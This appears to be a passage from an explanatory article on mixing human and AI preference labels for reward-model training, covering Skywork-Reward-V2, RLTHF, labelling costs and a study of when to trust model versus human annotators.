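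Reversing the order or adding more judges averages out differences between judges but doesn't remove a bias they all share, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out. In that study, AI judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the length of its text, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, but people's ratings of the same samples did not, so the AI ratings alone would have seemed to confirm the self-descriptions.

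### Human labels that guide millions of automatic ones

The largest published attempt to combine human and AI labels is Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources and used a small number of human checks to decide which to trust. People took part only in the first stage, which had eight rounds:

1. Annotators check a sample of pairs, which then serve as a test set.
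2. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models and is tested on the human-checked ones.
3. A program looks for unchecked pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models label these pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and their votes are combined.

For each pair the reward model gets wrong, the program retrieves eight similar ones. If the reward model gives the right answer with probability p, the program retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a confidence of 60% leads to four new pairs and 95% to only one. Labelling therefore concentrates on the kinds of pairs on which the reward model does worst.

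The first stage produced about a million pairs. In the second, reward models and language models sorted the remaining millions of pairs without further human work, leaving 26 million. If each of the team's 80,000 to 120,000 human annotations covered a different pair, the annotated pairs equal less than half a percent of the 26 million.

In a test of the first round, the small human contribution accounted for most of the improvement. Filtering new data with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples improved their result by 0.9 points. Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting model. With filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had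 70 billion.

The quality of the human work also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers produced the cheapest human comparisons, which improved the reward model by only 0.4 points over automatic ones. Guidelines written for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2.

### Sending only some pairs to people

A developer can save more by paying people to label only the pairs an AI judge probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for these pairs by having GPT-4o label every pair and training a reward model on the labels. It then sorts the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose than the one it rejected.

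Pairs at the top of the list are mostly labelled correctly. At the very bottom, the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o rejected much higher than the other, and the method reverses the label. People judge the pairs just above these. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the most reliable AI labels, and the process starts again.

| | Conversations | Reddit summaries |
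|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs labelled by people | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy before and after human labels | 74.7% → 89.6% | 78.8% → 88.0% |
| Win rate of a model trained on AI labels alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| With the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| With human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| With human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selected labels did better than the same number of random ones, and even better than labelling every pair. Xu and colleagues attribute the second result to their method leaving out noisy pairs. The accuracies are surprisingly high, though, because reward models that Lee and colleagues trained entirely on human labels from the same two sources predicted only 72% to 79% of people's choices. The labels in the newer test were probably cleaner than ordinary human judgements, which would make errors easier to find.

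Labelling 10,000 pairs this way with a 7% human share would cost $480 instead of $6,700, at $0.67 per human comparison and $0.0011 per AI comparison. Human comparisons would account for $469 of the $480, so any further saving has to come from choosing the pairs better.

It is hard to tell when to use a model's answer instead of a person's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. They picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. A vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either one had it would have given 78.0%. But across 260 ways of setting up the choice, even the best rule for choosing between the two sources averaged 0.3 points worse than the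 better source alone.

These were not preference pairs, and most of the rules relied on the model's or the person's confidence, which can be a poor guide. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items in a task about empathy, but only 38% of those labels were correct. *RLTHF* instead uses disagreement between the labels and a reward model, which may work better when the AI judge's mistakes conflict with a pattern in its other choices. It can't find a mistake that the judge makes consistently, because the reward model will have learned it too.

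AI suggestions may also make people less accurate. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, but those who saw a model's suggested answers were right only 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't establish cause, but the result is still a reason to check whether annotators with AI assistants, such as those at Skywork, correct the model's errors or repeat them.

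### What people are still paid for in 2026

The case for human work is clearest in evaluation. Shi and colleagues recruited 416 raters, who made 35,613 judgements. They required reference answers to be at least 90% accurate and to come from experts or carefully checked keys, and they rejected some existing benchmarks for relying on untested AI judges. In their data, a person's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than two models' mistakes did with each other, so a human opinion added more information than a second model's.

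NVIDIA bought new comparisons for Nemotron 3.5, while Amazon bought none for Rufus-Air and used an existing reward model. That model may itself depend partly on human labels, as Skywork's does, so a project can avoid the expense and still rely on human judgement.

Expert answers are still worth paying for where models are weak, as in healthcare and law. Elsewhere, people increasingly work on text that a model has drafted. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) examines how a developer with AI-written outputs should divide a fixed budget between correct answers and human preferences, and derives a rule for choosing which items to pay for.

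The evidence on rubrics is weaker. Skywork's annotators edited and verified the guidelines that models had drafted for the human-checked pairs, but Liu and colleagues give no separate price for this work. It is therefore still unclear whether an hour of an expert's time is better spent on a rubric, an answer or a set of comparisons.
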